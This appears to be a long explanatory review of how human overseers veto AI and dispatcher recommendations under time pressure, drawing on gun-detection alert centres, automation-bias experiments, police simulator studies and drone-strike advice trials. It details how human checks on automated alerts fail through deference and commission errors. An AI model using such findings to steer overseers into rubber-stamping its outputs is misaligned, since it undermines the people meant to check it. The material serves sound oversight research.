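# Training human overseers to veto AI recommendations under time pressure

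## What a veto is, how simulators test it, and how it is scored

A human overseer is a person with the authority to accept or reject what an automated system recommends or is about to do. A veto is a rejection made before the recommendation takes effect. Security analysts, air-defence crews and people who supervise software agents can all hold vetoes, and some have only seconds to use them. Some of the most closely related evidence on training people for such quick decisions comes from police firearms training, where officers use simulators to practise deciding whether to shoot.

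School security offers an example. A brochure from ZeroEyes (2026), an American company that sells gun-detection software, describes how the software scans ordinary camera feeds for visible firearms and alerts an operations centre when it finds a possible one. An analyst there, a police or military veteran, decides whether the object is a real gun, looks at what the person is doing and who else is near, and checks any other camera angles. If the analyst confirms the gun, the centre contacts 911. The company says its fastest confirmations take three to five seconds, but the brochure gives no error rate. Other firms involve more people in the decision. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) follows an alert from Omnilert's software to the company's reviewers, then to school staff, who decide whether to involve the police. According to a lawsuit, this process still ended with officers holding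 teenagers at gunpoint over a bag of Doritos in Baltimore County in 2025.

A veto is one small part of what researchers mean by human oversight. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as deliberate human activity that combines monitoring a system with intervening in it. They include slower work, such as tracking a model's results over days or weeks to prevent future harm. The veto belongs to their real-time layer, where a person stops or changes a single output before it does harm. To intervene at all, they add, the overseer must understand when action is needed and have the control to carry it out. An analyst therefore has no real veto without both a frame clear enough to show that the "gun" is an umbrella and a way to stop the call.

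### The outcomes of a single alert

An alert is either right or wrong, and the overseer either accepts it or vetoes it. That gives four outcomes.

| | Overseer accepts | Overseer vetoes |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct alert (there is a gun)** | Correct acceptance | Wrong veto |
| **False alarm (there is no gun)** | Commission error | Correct veto |

An overseer who accepts a false weapon alert makes a commission error, which sends armed officers towards a pupil with an umbrella. If the overseer wrongly vetoes a real alert, nobody is sent to deal with an armed person in the building. Training that reduces one of these errors can easily increase the other, so a trial should report both.

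The outcomes in the table also depend on timing. Some systems do nothing until a person confirms, while others go ahead unless a person objects. In the second kind of system, a correct veto that arrives too late has the same effect as a commission error.

The omission error is not in the table. In this error, the camera fails to report a gun that is there, and the person, getting no alert, does nothing. Skill at vetoing would not have helped directly, because there was no recommendation to reject. The error still matters for training, because attending to alerts may leave an overseer with less attention for the screens without them.

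### Automation bias, compliance and reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking the evidence. It can produce both commission and omission errors. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured both in one experiment. Eighty students flew simulated flights on a desktop computer, tracking a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and indicated which button to press. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event six times and gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted six times. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always correct.

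Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, while students without it, who had to watch the gauges themselves, missed 0.18. Those with the aid also obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one of them made no such commission errors, and 23% made all six.

The students followed the aid into error even though they underestimated its accuracy. They guessed that it was right about 82% of the time, when it was actually right about 94% of the time. This is a problem for any training that consists of a warning that machines make mistakes. The aid did improve performance, as students who used it got 88.67 of the 100 events right, compared with 83.68 without it. These were undergraduates earning course credit with nothing at stake, so the rates themselves should not be applied to analysts or police officers, though the pattern is harder to dismiss.

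The opposite failing, algorithm aversion, leads to wrong vetoes. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes it as rejecting automated advice in favour of one's own judgement, sometimes even with evidence that the machine is more reliable.

*Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler) defines compliance as the tendency to take the action an alert calls for, and reliance as the tendency not to act when there is no alert. A veto is a refusal to comply, and an omission error occurs when the overseer relies on a machine that has missed something. One might expect false alarms to reduce only compliance, and misses to reduce only reliance.

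*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested that expectation on 32 students, who kept a drifting cursor on target while reading a deliberately awkward gauge for signs of system failure. The 80 scored trials lasted 30 seconds each, and half included a real failure. One group had a perfect aid and one had no aid. A third had an aid that caught all 40 failures but also raised 32 false alarms, and a fourth had an aid that missed 32 failures but raised no false alarms. The experimenters told each group beforehand which kind of error to expect.

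The students with the false-alarm-prone aid accepted 93% of its correct alerts and 35% of its wrong ones, so they vetoed about two thirds of the false alarms but also a few correct alerts. They also steered worse than the group with the perfect aid, even on trials where nothing failed and the aid was silent. This suggests that they had stopped trusting its silence too and were reading the gauge themselves. False alarms damaged both compliance and reliance, while misses seemed to damage only reliance. With about eight students in each group, the sizes of these effects are rough, but the "cry wolf" problem here goes beyond people ignoring alarms, because false alarms also take attention away from the rest of the job.

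The group with the miss-prone aid overlooked only 5% of the events the aid missed, whereas Skitka's students overlooked about 41% of the events on which their aid was silent. Dixon's students expected misses and met them constantly, while Skitka's met only six in a hundred events. That rarity probably explains part of the difference, and a good machine's errors are also rare. The two tasks differed in other ways, however, including the time allowed (at least 18 seconds in one and 10 in the other).

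### The three kinds of use-of-force simulator

*The Effectiveness of Use of Force Simulation Training*, Bennell and Jones's review for the Canadian government, describes how police trainers came to use simulators. They started with bull's-eye targets, then moved to the FBI's mock streets with pop-up figures, then to staged encounters with fellow officers as suspects, and then to projected film. According to Bennell and Jones, the weakness of the old firing range was that it taught isolated skills in calm conditions and didn't train officers to make decisions.

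The screen simulator in their review projects life-size video in front of a trainee whose pistol emits infrared light instead of bullets. The video branches according to the trainee's actions or inaction, raising or lowering the threat, and an instructor at a console can override the computer's choice of branch. Afterwards the system prints a summary of shots fired, their accuracy, harm to innocent people, failure to shoot in time, and any use of more force than the scene required. The equipment dates from the early 2000s, but its summary already separates the two errors that matter for a veto, which are acting wrongly and failing to act in time.

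Virtual reality replaces the film with a computer-generated scene, usually through a headset. The better systems record shots and movement and can change the suspect's behaviour in response to what the officer says or does. Many smaller police forces cannot afford them. Live role-play needs less technology and more people. Instructors or actors play out a script in a furnished room, the officer carries a safe version of the usual equipment, and an instructor scores the decision. In all three formats, heart-rate monitors under the clothing can add a measure of stress.

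The test format may affect the score. *Police lethal force errors and stress physiology* (2023) reports on 187 Canadian officers who completed both video and live scenarios as part of their yearly requalification. Instructors marked each decision right or wrong, counting both shooting in a no-shoot scenario and failing to use necessary force as errors. Officers erred in 5.92% of decisions on video and 0.81% live, although their heart rates were higher in the live scenarios (a peak of about 127 beats a minute, against 115 on video and 79 at rest). Most of the gap came from no-shoot scenarios, where officers erred in 7.55% of decisions on video and made no errors live. However, the scripts differed between formats, and the only live no-shoot scenario was an encounter with a person in a mental health crisis, so the study can't separate the effect of the format from that of the script.

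This equipment tests a veto only if someone adds a claim for the trainee to reject. In an ordinary shoot/don't-shoot task, an officer must fire at armed targets and hold fire at unarmed ones, judging the scene unaided. The task is closer to oversight when a dispatcher first says that the man has a gun. Shooting when the dispatcher is wrong then resembles a commission error, and holding fire too long when the dispatcher is right resembles a wrong veto. Even then, the claim comes from a person, not an AI, and the officer faces a kind of danger that an analyst in an operations centre does not.

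### Sensitivity and criterion

If trainees veto more false alarms after a course than before it, they may have become better at telling a gun from an umbrella, or they may simply need more evidence before they accept an alarm. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using it to analyse the oversight of AI.

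The calculation needs two numbers. H is the share of correct alerts that the overseer accepts. F is the share of wrong alerts that the overseer accepts, in other words the commission-error rate. (Textbooks usually call F the false-alarm rate, which invites confusion with the machine's own false alarms.) Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) about −1. The picture behind the formulas is that each alert gives the overseer an impression of some strength. Correct alerts give stronger impressions on average, wrong alerts weaker ones, and the two bell curves overlap. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between their peaks. The overseer accepts whatever falls above a cut-off, and the criterion, c, is the position of that cut-off relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A positive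 c means that the person demands a lot of evidence before accepting; a negative c means that the person accepts readily. The formulas assume that the two curves have the same width, which is a convenience and may not hold.

A group of trainees might accept 90% of correct alerts and 30% of wrong alerts before a course, then 80% of correct alerts and 15% of wrong alerts after it.

| | Before | After |
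|---|---|---|
| H, correct alerts accepted | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| F, wrong alerts accepted | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Wrong vetoes per 100 correct alerts | 10 | 20 |
| Commission errors per 100 wrong alerts | 30 | 15 |
| d′ | 1.81 | 1.88 |
| c | −0.38 | +0.10 |

The course halved commission errors and, with equal numbers of right and wrong alerts, raised overall accuracy from 80% to 82.5%, but d′ hardly changed. A trainee who got no better at telling guns from umbrellas and only shifted the cut-off to +0.10 would accept about 79% of correct alerts and 16% of wrong ones, almost the same result. If the course had kept H at 0.90 while cutting F to 0.15, d′ would have reached 2.32, which would be evidence of better discrimination.

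A shift in criterion can still be useful. If commission errors are much the more harmful mistake, a more sceptical overseer is better, and an instruction to be more sceptical costs less than a training course. The right cut-off depends on how harmful each kind of error is and how often alerts are right.

Two experiments on AI advice show why trainers should measure both sensitivity (d′) and how much evidence people need before saying yes, then decide what to teach. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Some of them saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy and d′ did not differ between groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before saying the theme was there. Greater knowledge of the task improved sensitivity but did not protect against this shift.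 The study applies to vetoes only by analogy, because its H counts themes correctly spotted, not advice correctly accepted. Each person also judged only 20 puzzles.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, score advice-taking using ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions on matters such as skin cancer and deepfakes. When the AI contradicted a person's first answer, people adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Putting those pooled shares into the formulas gives a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63, which means these people could barely tell good advice from bad and leaned heavily towards rejecting it. Their typical mistake in a disagreement was vetoing correct advice, the opposite of the mistake Skitka's students made, so a course that taught them to veto more would have made them worse. They also had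 an answer of their own to defend, unlike an analyst who looks at a camera only because an alert has appeared.

The measures also require many decisions. A single trainee who judges 100 correct and 100 wrong alerts yields a d′ with a standard error of about 0.2, three times the change in the worked example. Officers in the requalification study faced five scenarios each, far too few to score anyone this way. A person who makes no errors of one kind has an H of 1 or an F of 0, for which z is infinite. Dixon and colleagues made the usual correction of counting half an error in place of zero.

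### Rules that ask for trained overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act provides for human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including the ability to disregard or override their output, and Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that weapon systems allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and calls for adequate training of operators and commanders. The non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, goes furthest on training. Under the declaration, as quoted by Kahn and colleagues, states should train personnel to understand the limits of these systems and "to mitigate the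 risk of automation bias".

None of these demands for training is evidence that training works. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) reviews measures for improving oversight, including training, and finds their benefits inconsistent. The European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS (2025), counts oversight as effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, so proof that overseers attended training is not enough. Langer, Lazar and Baum, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare simple checklists, which may be ineffective, with empirical tests, which take far more resources and have to cover many different settings. For a gun-alert centre, an empirical test would mean slipping several hundred alerts already known to be right or wrong into the analysts' queue and counting H and F.

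## Simulator experiments in which officers are given wrong information

A dispatcher's mistaken report of a gun is the closest equivalent in police work to a machine's false alarm. Researchers have recreated this situation by deliberately giving officers wrong reports in simulator experiments. One real shooting was a major reason for this research.

### The shooting of Tamir Rice

On 22 November 2014 a man in Cleveland, Ohio, called 911 about a "guy with a pistol" who was pointing it at people in a playground. According to the Justice Department, the caller added that the person was "probably a juvenile" and the gun "probably fake". Neither remark reached the two officers who responded. The dispatcher gave the call the highest priority and told them that a Black male "keeps pulling a gun out of his pants and pointing it at people". He was Tamir Rice, a 12-year-old with a toy airsoft pistol.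 One of the officers shot and killed him, firing within two seconds of opening the car door.

The emergency service did not pass the caller's doubts on to the officers. The city later suspended the call-taker for eight days for allegedly not telling the dispatcher what the caller had said, according to Police Magazine's *Cleveland Dispatcher Disciplined Over Tamir Rice Shooting* (2017). A gun detector can lose information in the same way if it computes a 55% chance that an object is a gun but shows the analyst only the word "gun".

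Rice's pistol looked almost exactly like a real one, so a longer look might not have changed the officer's mind, but the caller's two remarks might have. Officers in the experiments face an easier problem, because a good look at a phone or a wallet shows that it isn't a gun.

### Taylor's dispatch experiment

Paul Taylor, a criminologist and former police officer, set up an experiment after learning that the dispatch about Rice had been wrong, according to an article that dagblog (2020) reposted. Taylor (2019), in *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force*, randomly assigned 306 serving officers to hear different versions of the same radio call. Police1's *How 'dispatch priming' can drive some disastrous shooting decisions* describes the procedure most fully. The officers came from 18 agencies in two American states and averaged 11 years' experience. Each stood alone in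 front of a blank simulator screen, holding a laser pistol, and heard a report of a possible trespass by an unfamiliar white man who was walking around a house and peering in at the windows. A control group of 100 heard nothing more. On the way, half of the others heard an update that the man "appears to be holding a gun", and the other half heard that he "appears to be talking on a cell phone".

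All the officers then saw a video of a man who matched the description, facing them with his hands in his jacket. After a few seconds he pulled out his right hand and pointed either a phone, held as if to film, or a handgun at them. Each officer saw one of these two versions at random, regardless of what the dispatcher had told them.

| What the dispatcher added | Shot the man with the phone | Shot the man with the gun |
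|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control group) | 28% | 100% |
| "Appears to be holding a gun" | 62% | 100% |
| "Appears to be talking on a cell phone" | 6% | 100% |

Among the officers who were told about a gun and met a man with a phone, 62% fired, the equivalent of a commission error, and 38% held fire, the equivalent of a veto. More than a quarter of the control group also fired at the phone, so the wrong report accounts for only the difference of 34 percentage points between the groups. If the random assignment split each group evenly, only about 50 officers in each saw the phone, and the margin of error on that difference is about 18 points either way. The effect is clearly there, but it could be anywhere from about 16 to 52 points.

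Taylor attributes the result to confirmation bias, the tendency to keep a first interpretation and notice mainly what supports it. In a university release, *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020), Taylor also rejects the simpler explanation that officers always err on the side of their own safety. The 6% figure supports this rejection, because a man thrusting an unknown object at an officer looks equally dangerous in all three groups, yet officers who expected a phone nearly always held fire.

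The last column of the table shows that every officer shot the armed man, so H, the share of real threats acted on, was 1 in every group. The experiment therefore can't show whether the gun report made officers worse at distinguishing guns from phones or only readier to fire. The armed man also tested the opposite mistake, since officers who had heard about a phone had received the equivalent of a machine's miss. They all fired, but Taylor observed that they fired much later than the others. That observation is anecdotal, but it matters because a delay was the only harm from a wrongly reassuring message that this video could have shown.

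Officers did not seem to know what had influenced them. When Taylor talked to them afterwards, they often attributed their decision to the movement of the hand coming out of the pocket. "None of them brought up the dispatch information," Taylor told the newspaper Inlander. A manager who asks an analyst why they accepted a false alarm may likewise get a sincere answer that leaves out the alert itself. The article that dagblog reposted quotes Taylor as saying that neither length of service nor SWAT team membership made any difference, although an experiment of this size could easily have missed a modest benefit from experience.

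### How the diffusion model divides up a decision

Taylor's experiment shows that the report changed officers' decisions, but each officer made only one decision, which is too few to show how it did so. *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot*, by Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac, examines how prior information affects these decisions, using a desktop shooting task and the drift diffusion model, a widely used mathematical account of quick choices between two options.

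The model treats a decision as a point moving between two boundaries, "shoot" at the top and "don't shoot" at the bottom. The point's starting position, β, represents any leaning the person has before seeing the target. A β of 0.5 is halfway between the boundaries, and a higher value is closer to "shoot".

Once the target appears, evidence moves the point up or down in small, noisy steps. The average speed and direction of this movement is the drift rate, δ. A clearly visible gun produces a strong upward drift and a clearly visible phone a strong downward one, while a blurred picture produces a weak drift in either direction. The person acts when the point reaches one of two boundaries, and the distance between them is the threshold, α. Cautious people set the boundaries far apart. They decide more slowly but make fewer errors, because a run of misleading steps is less likely to carry the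 point to the wrong boundary. Non-decision time, τ, is the time spent on everything else, such as taking in the image and pressing the button.

Researchers estimate all four quantities from people's choices and response times together, because different combinations of the quantities can lead to the same choice. For example, slow evidence with a low threshold may produce similar decisions to fast evidence with a high one (Harman, Zhang and Greening, 2019, *Basic Processes in Dynamic Decision Making*).

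If a false report shifted only the starting point, its effect would depend heavily on the time available. Suppose that a man is unarmed, that the evidence drifts towards "don't shoot" with strength v, and that the noise has a standard deviation of 1 over one second. The chance of a wrongful shot is then

P = (e^(2vβα) − 1) / (e^(2vα) − 1)

The table uses invented values. The decision times are averages for someone with a neutral starting point and a drift of 2.

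| Threshold α (mean decision time) | Neutral start: β = 0.5, v = 2 | Start nearer "shoot": β = 0.7, v = 2 | Weaker evidence: β = 0.5, v = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0.19 seconds) | 12% | 29% | 27% |
| 2 (0.48 seconds) | 2% | 9% | 12% |
| 3 (0.75 seconds) | 0.2% | 3% | 5% |

The shifted start adds about 17 wrongful shots for every 100 unarmed men at the lowest threshold, but only two or three at the highest. A person in a hurry sets the boundaries close together, so a point that starts near the wrong one can reach it before much evidence has arrived. With more time, the evidence usually moves the point back. Johnson and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation based on their officers' data. With a fixed racial bias in the starting point, the bias in decisions shrank to zero as the threshold rose.

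In the right-hand column, the person starts out neutral, but the phone looks less clearly like a phone, so the evidence is half as strong. More time still helps, but less than it does for a biased start, cutting the extra wrongful shots from 15 per 100 to four or five. Slowing people down is therefore a very good remedy for a biased start but a weaker one for biased evidence, so it matters for training which part of the decision a false report affects.

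### Where the effect of a false report lies

In Johnson and colleagues' task, a message such as "The suspect is an armed Black male" appeared for two seconds. After a few empty street or park scenes, a man appeared holding either a handgun or something harmless, such as a wallet. Participants had 650 milliseconds to press "shoot" or "don't shoot", and then learned whether they had been right. The message always gave the man's race and sex correctly. On half the trials it also described him as armed, which was true 75% of the time. When it didn't mention a weapon, 25% of the men were armed. Participants knew that the weapon information would "generally (but not always)" be correct, but not how often.

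The researchers first ran this task with 102 students and 51 officers, then repeated it with 118 students and another 100 officers, half of whom worked without any messages. These are the error rates from the repeat.

| | Shot an unarmed man | Failed to shoot an armed man |
|---|---|---|
| Officers, message mentioned a weapon | 21.7% | 14.5% |
| Officers, message gave only race and sex | 13.3% | 25.0% |
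| Students, message mentioned a weapon | 29.2% | 18.9% |
| Students, message gave only race and sex | 18.5% | 32.9% |
| Students, no message | 20.7% | 24.0% |

A false weapon message therefore raised wrongful shots in both groups, but it was not foolish to rely on the messages. If messages describe 100 men as armed and are wrong about 25 of them, the students' rates imply about four fewer failures to shoot an armed man and about two more wrongful shots than with no message. Whether that is a good trade-off depends on how one weighs the two errors, and the right weights may differ between an armed officer and a security analyst. Training people to ignore such reports altogether would remove both the benefit and the harm.

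The weapon message produced extra wrongful shots by changing the drift rate, which is how fast evidence builds up towards a decision. Evidence built up faster towards "shoot" when the message was right, and more slowly towards "don't shoot" when it was wrong. In both groups and both rounds of the experiment, the message also moved the starting point away from "shoot". Johnson and colleagues had expected the word "armed" to move it towards "shoot" before the man appeared.

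This odd result might mean that the starting point doesn't measure what it is supposed to. To check, the researchers varied the points at stake for 102 other students, who received no messages. In one block, students earned 25 points for shooting an armed man and lost only 5 for shooting an unarmed man. In the other, the points favoured holding fire. The estimated starting point was 0.535 when the points favoured shooting and 0.497 when they didn't, so it does shift when people deliberately lean towards one answer. However, the points also changed the drift rate, which suggests that a reason to expect or prefer one answer rarely affects just one part of a decision.

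Signal detection theory, from the previous section, gives a simpler picture of the same data. Calculated from the share of armed men whom officers shot (H) and the share of unarmed men whom they shot (F), d′ was about 1.84 with the weapon message and 1.79 without it, so officers could tell guns from harmless objects about equally well in both cases. The criterion moved from about +0.22 without the message to −0.14 with it. This fits the diffusion results, in which the message shifted the drift towards "shoot" by similar amounts for guns and for harmless objects, so everything looked a little more like a gun. A trainer who saw only the change in criterion might conclude that officers had decided in advance to be less careful, but the starting points in the diffusion model contradict that.

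Johnson and colleagues offer two explanations for why participants initially leaned away from shooting but then shot more unarmed men. They suggest that participants overcorrected at the start because they knew the message could be wrong. Several officers and students said they had tried to ignore it. The researchers also suspect that the message changed what people looked for, without their noticing, from "what object is that person holding?" to "is the person holding a gun?" They didn't measure where anyone looked, so this is a guess, though it matches what Taylor's officers reported after their own decisions. If it is right, a general warning that reports can be wrong may do little good. These participants had received one, and many seem to have tried to act on it, but it didn't stop the message from affecting how they identified the object.

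Officers outperformed students. They extracted better evidence from the pictures and set somewhat higher thresholds, and their longer non-decision times may reflect their age. But the false weapon message raised wrongful shots by about 8 percentage points among officers and 11 among students, compared with a message that gave only race and sex, so most of the effect remained among officers. The officers were volunteers, and the comparison can't separate the effect of police training from differences in who joins the police.

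The study's main purpose was to examine racial bias. Without any message, students shot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. With accurate advance information about race, neither group showed any sign of racial bias. This finding does not fully generalize beyond the task. In Pleskac, Cesario and colleagues' *Modeling police officers' deadly force decisions in an immersive shooting simulator*, 659 Milwaukee officers responded to life-like video scenes. They mistakenly shot unarmed Black suspects more often than white ones when the suspects were not antagonistic, and the difference again arose as evidence built up. Each scene opened with dispatch information, for example about a traffic stop or a shoplifter, but this information was never false. Each officer made about 30 decisions, so a simulator of this kind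 could combine the realism of Taylor's experiment with enough trials to fit the diffusion model.

### How closely a dispatcher resembles a machine

Taylor told the magazine Forensic that the effect applies to advance information about a weapon "regardless of the source". That is a reasonable prediction, but neither Taylor nor Johnson and colleagues compared sources. The experiments in the next section show that people sometimes reverse their judgements on a robot's advice, but that alone doesn't establish that they would treat a dispatcher and a machine alike.

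The most important difference may be that an analyst can usually check an AI gun alert directly. Taylor's suspect had his hands in his jacket, so the dispatcher's message was about something the officer couldn't see. A man who was holding a gun a minute ago may well still have one, so an officer who disregarded the message would be ignoring good evidence. An analyst who receives a gun alert is usually looking at the same image that the software classified. The alert is still informative if the software is accurate, but the analyst can see what it refers to. These experiments can't settle whether this makes a false alarm easier to veto, or whether a box drawn around an umbrella makes it harder by drawing the eye to the features that resemble a gun.

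A dispatcher's report is also a single sentence that arrives before the encounter, whereas a machine may attach a score to its alert and update it as the camera gets a better view. Taylor did not tell officers how reliable the dispatcher was, and they could not learn it because each faced only one suspect, so they had to rely on whatever trust in dispatchers they had built up on the job. Johnson's participants got feedback on every trial and the effect remained, but their source was right three times out of four, so they had no reason to stop trusting it altogether. People might learn to reject a system's alerts if nearly all of them are false, as can happen when real guns are rare.

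The officer's action also differs from an analyst's. The dispatcher never recommended shooting, and no machine was about to act unless the officer objected. The officer had to get from "he has a gun" to "I should fire" alone, under a simulated threat to their own life, which may itself change the decision. An analyst who accepts an alert makes a phone call, which is easier to do and easier to take back.

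Some evidence from outside these two experiments suggests that prior information also shapes real police work. Gillooly (2021), quoted by the Council on Criminal Justice (2024), found that in calls about mental health or public assault, an officer was about 42 percentage points more likely to code the call as high priority at the scene if the dispatch centre had done so. Coding a call is very different from deciding to shoot, however. *Questions, Preconceptions and Reactions* (Barton, Vrij and Bull, 2002) describes a British study of 38 firearms officers who drove in pairs to a simulated incident. The pairs who asked the most questions about the suspect's weapon were the most likely to shoot when shooting was hard to justify. But officers who asked about a weapon may already have expected one, so the correlation doesn't show that the answers made them more likely to shoot.

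### What these experiments leave open for training

Random assignment makes Taylor's main result strong. Apart from what they heard, officers in the three groups should have differed only by chance, so the report caused the difference in shooting. Johnson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by varying the message from trial to trial for the same person. Together, the two studies show that advance information changes how people, including police officers, judge an object in front of them.

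Neither experiment shows whether training can remove the effect, because no participants were trained to resist it. The researchers mostly propose other measures. Johnson and colleagues suggest that dispatchers ask callers how sure they are and pass the answer on, which would have given the officers in Cleveland the words "probably fake". They also recommend practice at identifying weapons, because officers did better than students at this. Their experiment tested neither proposal. Taylor recommends tactics that give officers more time when the situation allows it. The diffusion model supports that advice, but if false reports mainly distort the evidence, it also predicts that some of the error will remain despite the extra time.

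In *"Engineering Resilience" Into Split-Second Shoot/No Shoot Decisions*, Taylor (2021) tested a change of procedure in a second randomised simulator experiment, with 313 officers. The experiment compared the positions in which officers held their pistols while facing someone whose hands were out of sight. Officers who pointed the muzzle lower made significantly better decisions and were only slightly slower to respond to real threats. The potential benefit is considerable, since Los Angeles police attributed 30 of their 211 shooting incidents from 2013 to 2017 to an officer's mistaken perception of a threat, according to figures Taylor cites. Lowering the muzzle doesn't require officers to doubt what they have been told. An operations centre could try something similar by requiring a second camera angle before anyone can confirm an alert, though this would delay confirmation by a few seconds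 when the gun is real.

A direct test of training would randomly assign officers or analysts to a course or to no course, then give both groups a mix of right and wrong reports. Each person would need to make many decisions, including some in scenes where a real gun is hard enough to spot that some people miss it. Taylor's scene with an armed man is too easy for this, because everyone shot him. A course that made trainees distrust every report could sharply reduce the 62% figure and still appear harmless on that video, unless researchers also timed the shots.

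## Experiments in which a machine gives the threat assessment

The officers in Taylor's experiment got their wrong information from a person. In other experiments, a machine judges whether a target is hostile, and the participant decides whether to act. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which police officers in a use-of-force simulator receive an AI's judgement that a suspect is armed. In the closest experiments, soldiers in simulators used aids that help them tell friends from enemies. The largest effects come from a simpler task, in which students and online volunteers took advice from a robot.

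### Deference to a robot that guesses

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with simulated drone strikes. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial pictures of buildings for 650 milliseconds each. Four were marked with a tick for enemies and four with a tilde for civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said whether it had shown enemies or allies and rated their confidence, and then a robot gave its opinion. Participants could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile or withdraw.

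The robot introduced itself as a fallible partner that could process the images. In fact it processed nothing, and the researchers had programmed it to disagree in half the trials, whatever the right answer was.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students in a laboratory | 423 American adults online |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Kept their answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
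| Reversed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Went against their first answer when deciding whether to fire, after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

That fall in accuracy applies only to the trials in which the robot disagreed. Over all 12 trials, accuracy fell by roughly 9 percentage points in the first experiment and 12 in the second. When the robot disagreed, participants in the second experiment ended up doing worse than chance. Most of their first answers were right, so a robot that disagreed at random was usually contradicting a right answer, and they switched to the robot's answer about two thirds of the time.

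With only two options, it makes sense to switch to an adviser's answer if the adviser is more likely to be right than you are. Participants in the second experiment believed the robot was, rating its ability at the task at an average of 3.78 on a five-point scale and their own at 2.85. In both experiments, people who rated the robot as more intelligent reversed their answers more often. Participants were wrong about the robot's accuracy, but they had almost no way to find out because nobody told them which answers were right.

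The one clue was how often the robot disagreed. If their mistakes were independent, a robot that was right 90% of the time would have disagreed with a person who was right 72% of the time in about a third of trials (0.72 × 0.10 + 0.28 × 0.90 = 0.32), or about four in 12. This robot disagreed in six. Few people would notice the difference in so short a session, but an organisation could if it recorded thousands of independent human judgements alongside the machine's.

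These results show deference under uncertainty, not under time pressure. The 650 milliseconds limited what participants could see, but afterwards they could think for as long as they liked. They couldn't look at the symbol again, so they had no way to check the robot's assessment. In this respect, the robot resembled Taylor's dispatcher more than a gun detector. Holbrook and colleagues add that the task wasn't particularly stressful and bears no resemblance to real military targeting. The 58% and 67% are therefore poor estimates of how often an analyst would accept a false alarm.

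Less confident participants were more likely to defer to the robot. In the first experiment, initial confidence averaged 66% among participants who kept their answer when the robot disagreed, and 49% among those who reversed it. The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-size physical robot had no more influence than a projection of it, and in the second experiment participants reversed their answer in 65.1% of disagreements with a plain machine that gave its verdict in a text box, compared with 67.9% for a talking humanoid. The smallness of this gap is relevant to most overseers, who get their alerts as text or boxes on a screen.

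Participants were also less willing to change "allies" to "enemies" than the reverse. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might resist a machine's wrong advice to do harm more than its wrong advice to refrain. A machine that wrongly cleared an armed person would be giving a security analyst the second kind of advice. But the participants were civilians who seemed reluctant even to simulate a killing, and people whose job is to stop attackers may show the opposite pattern.

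The researchers suggest making people deliberate before they see the AI's recommendation, a kind of measure that reduced overtrust in a study of meal planning. Their own results give some reason to doubt this would work, because every participant had already chosen an answer and rated their confidence in it before hearing from the robot, and most still deferred to it. Committing to a judgement first may help more when the person can go back and check it.

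### Cadets and civilians

In Kahn and colleagues' task, people could check the advice, at least in the easier rounds. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. They practised on five aircraft with feedback and no time limit, then classified ten more with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most trials they then received a recommendation, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers made the recommendation right or wrong at random.

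In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point took a survey identical to one that Horowitz and Kahn had run in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries. The researchers compared the cadets with a similar group from the 2022 survey, the 702 civilians who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Changed their answer after advice (summary tables) | 23% | 14% |
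| Changed their answer after advice (text of the paper) | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of easier trials with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of easier trials in which the advice was wrong (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The switching rates in the paper's text are about half those in its summary tables, and the paper doesn't explain why. Cadets switched roughly 40% less often than civilians in both sets of figures, so the comparison between the groups still holds, but the absolute rates are uncertain.

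That uncertainty affects the comparison with Holbrook's robot. Advice that is right half the time, at random, contradicts people in about half of trials, however good they are at the task. The civilians' 23% therefore means that they gave way in about 46% of disagreements, or about 23% if the lower figure is correct. Both rates are below those in the drone experiments, as one would expect if people defer less when they can check, though the tasks differ in many other ways.

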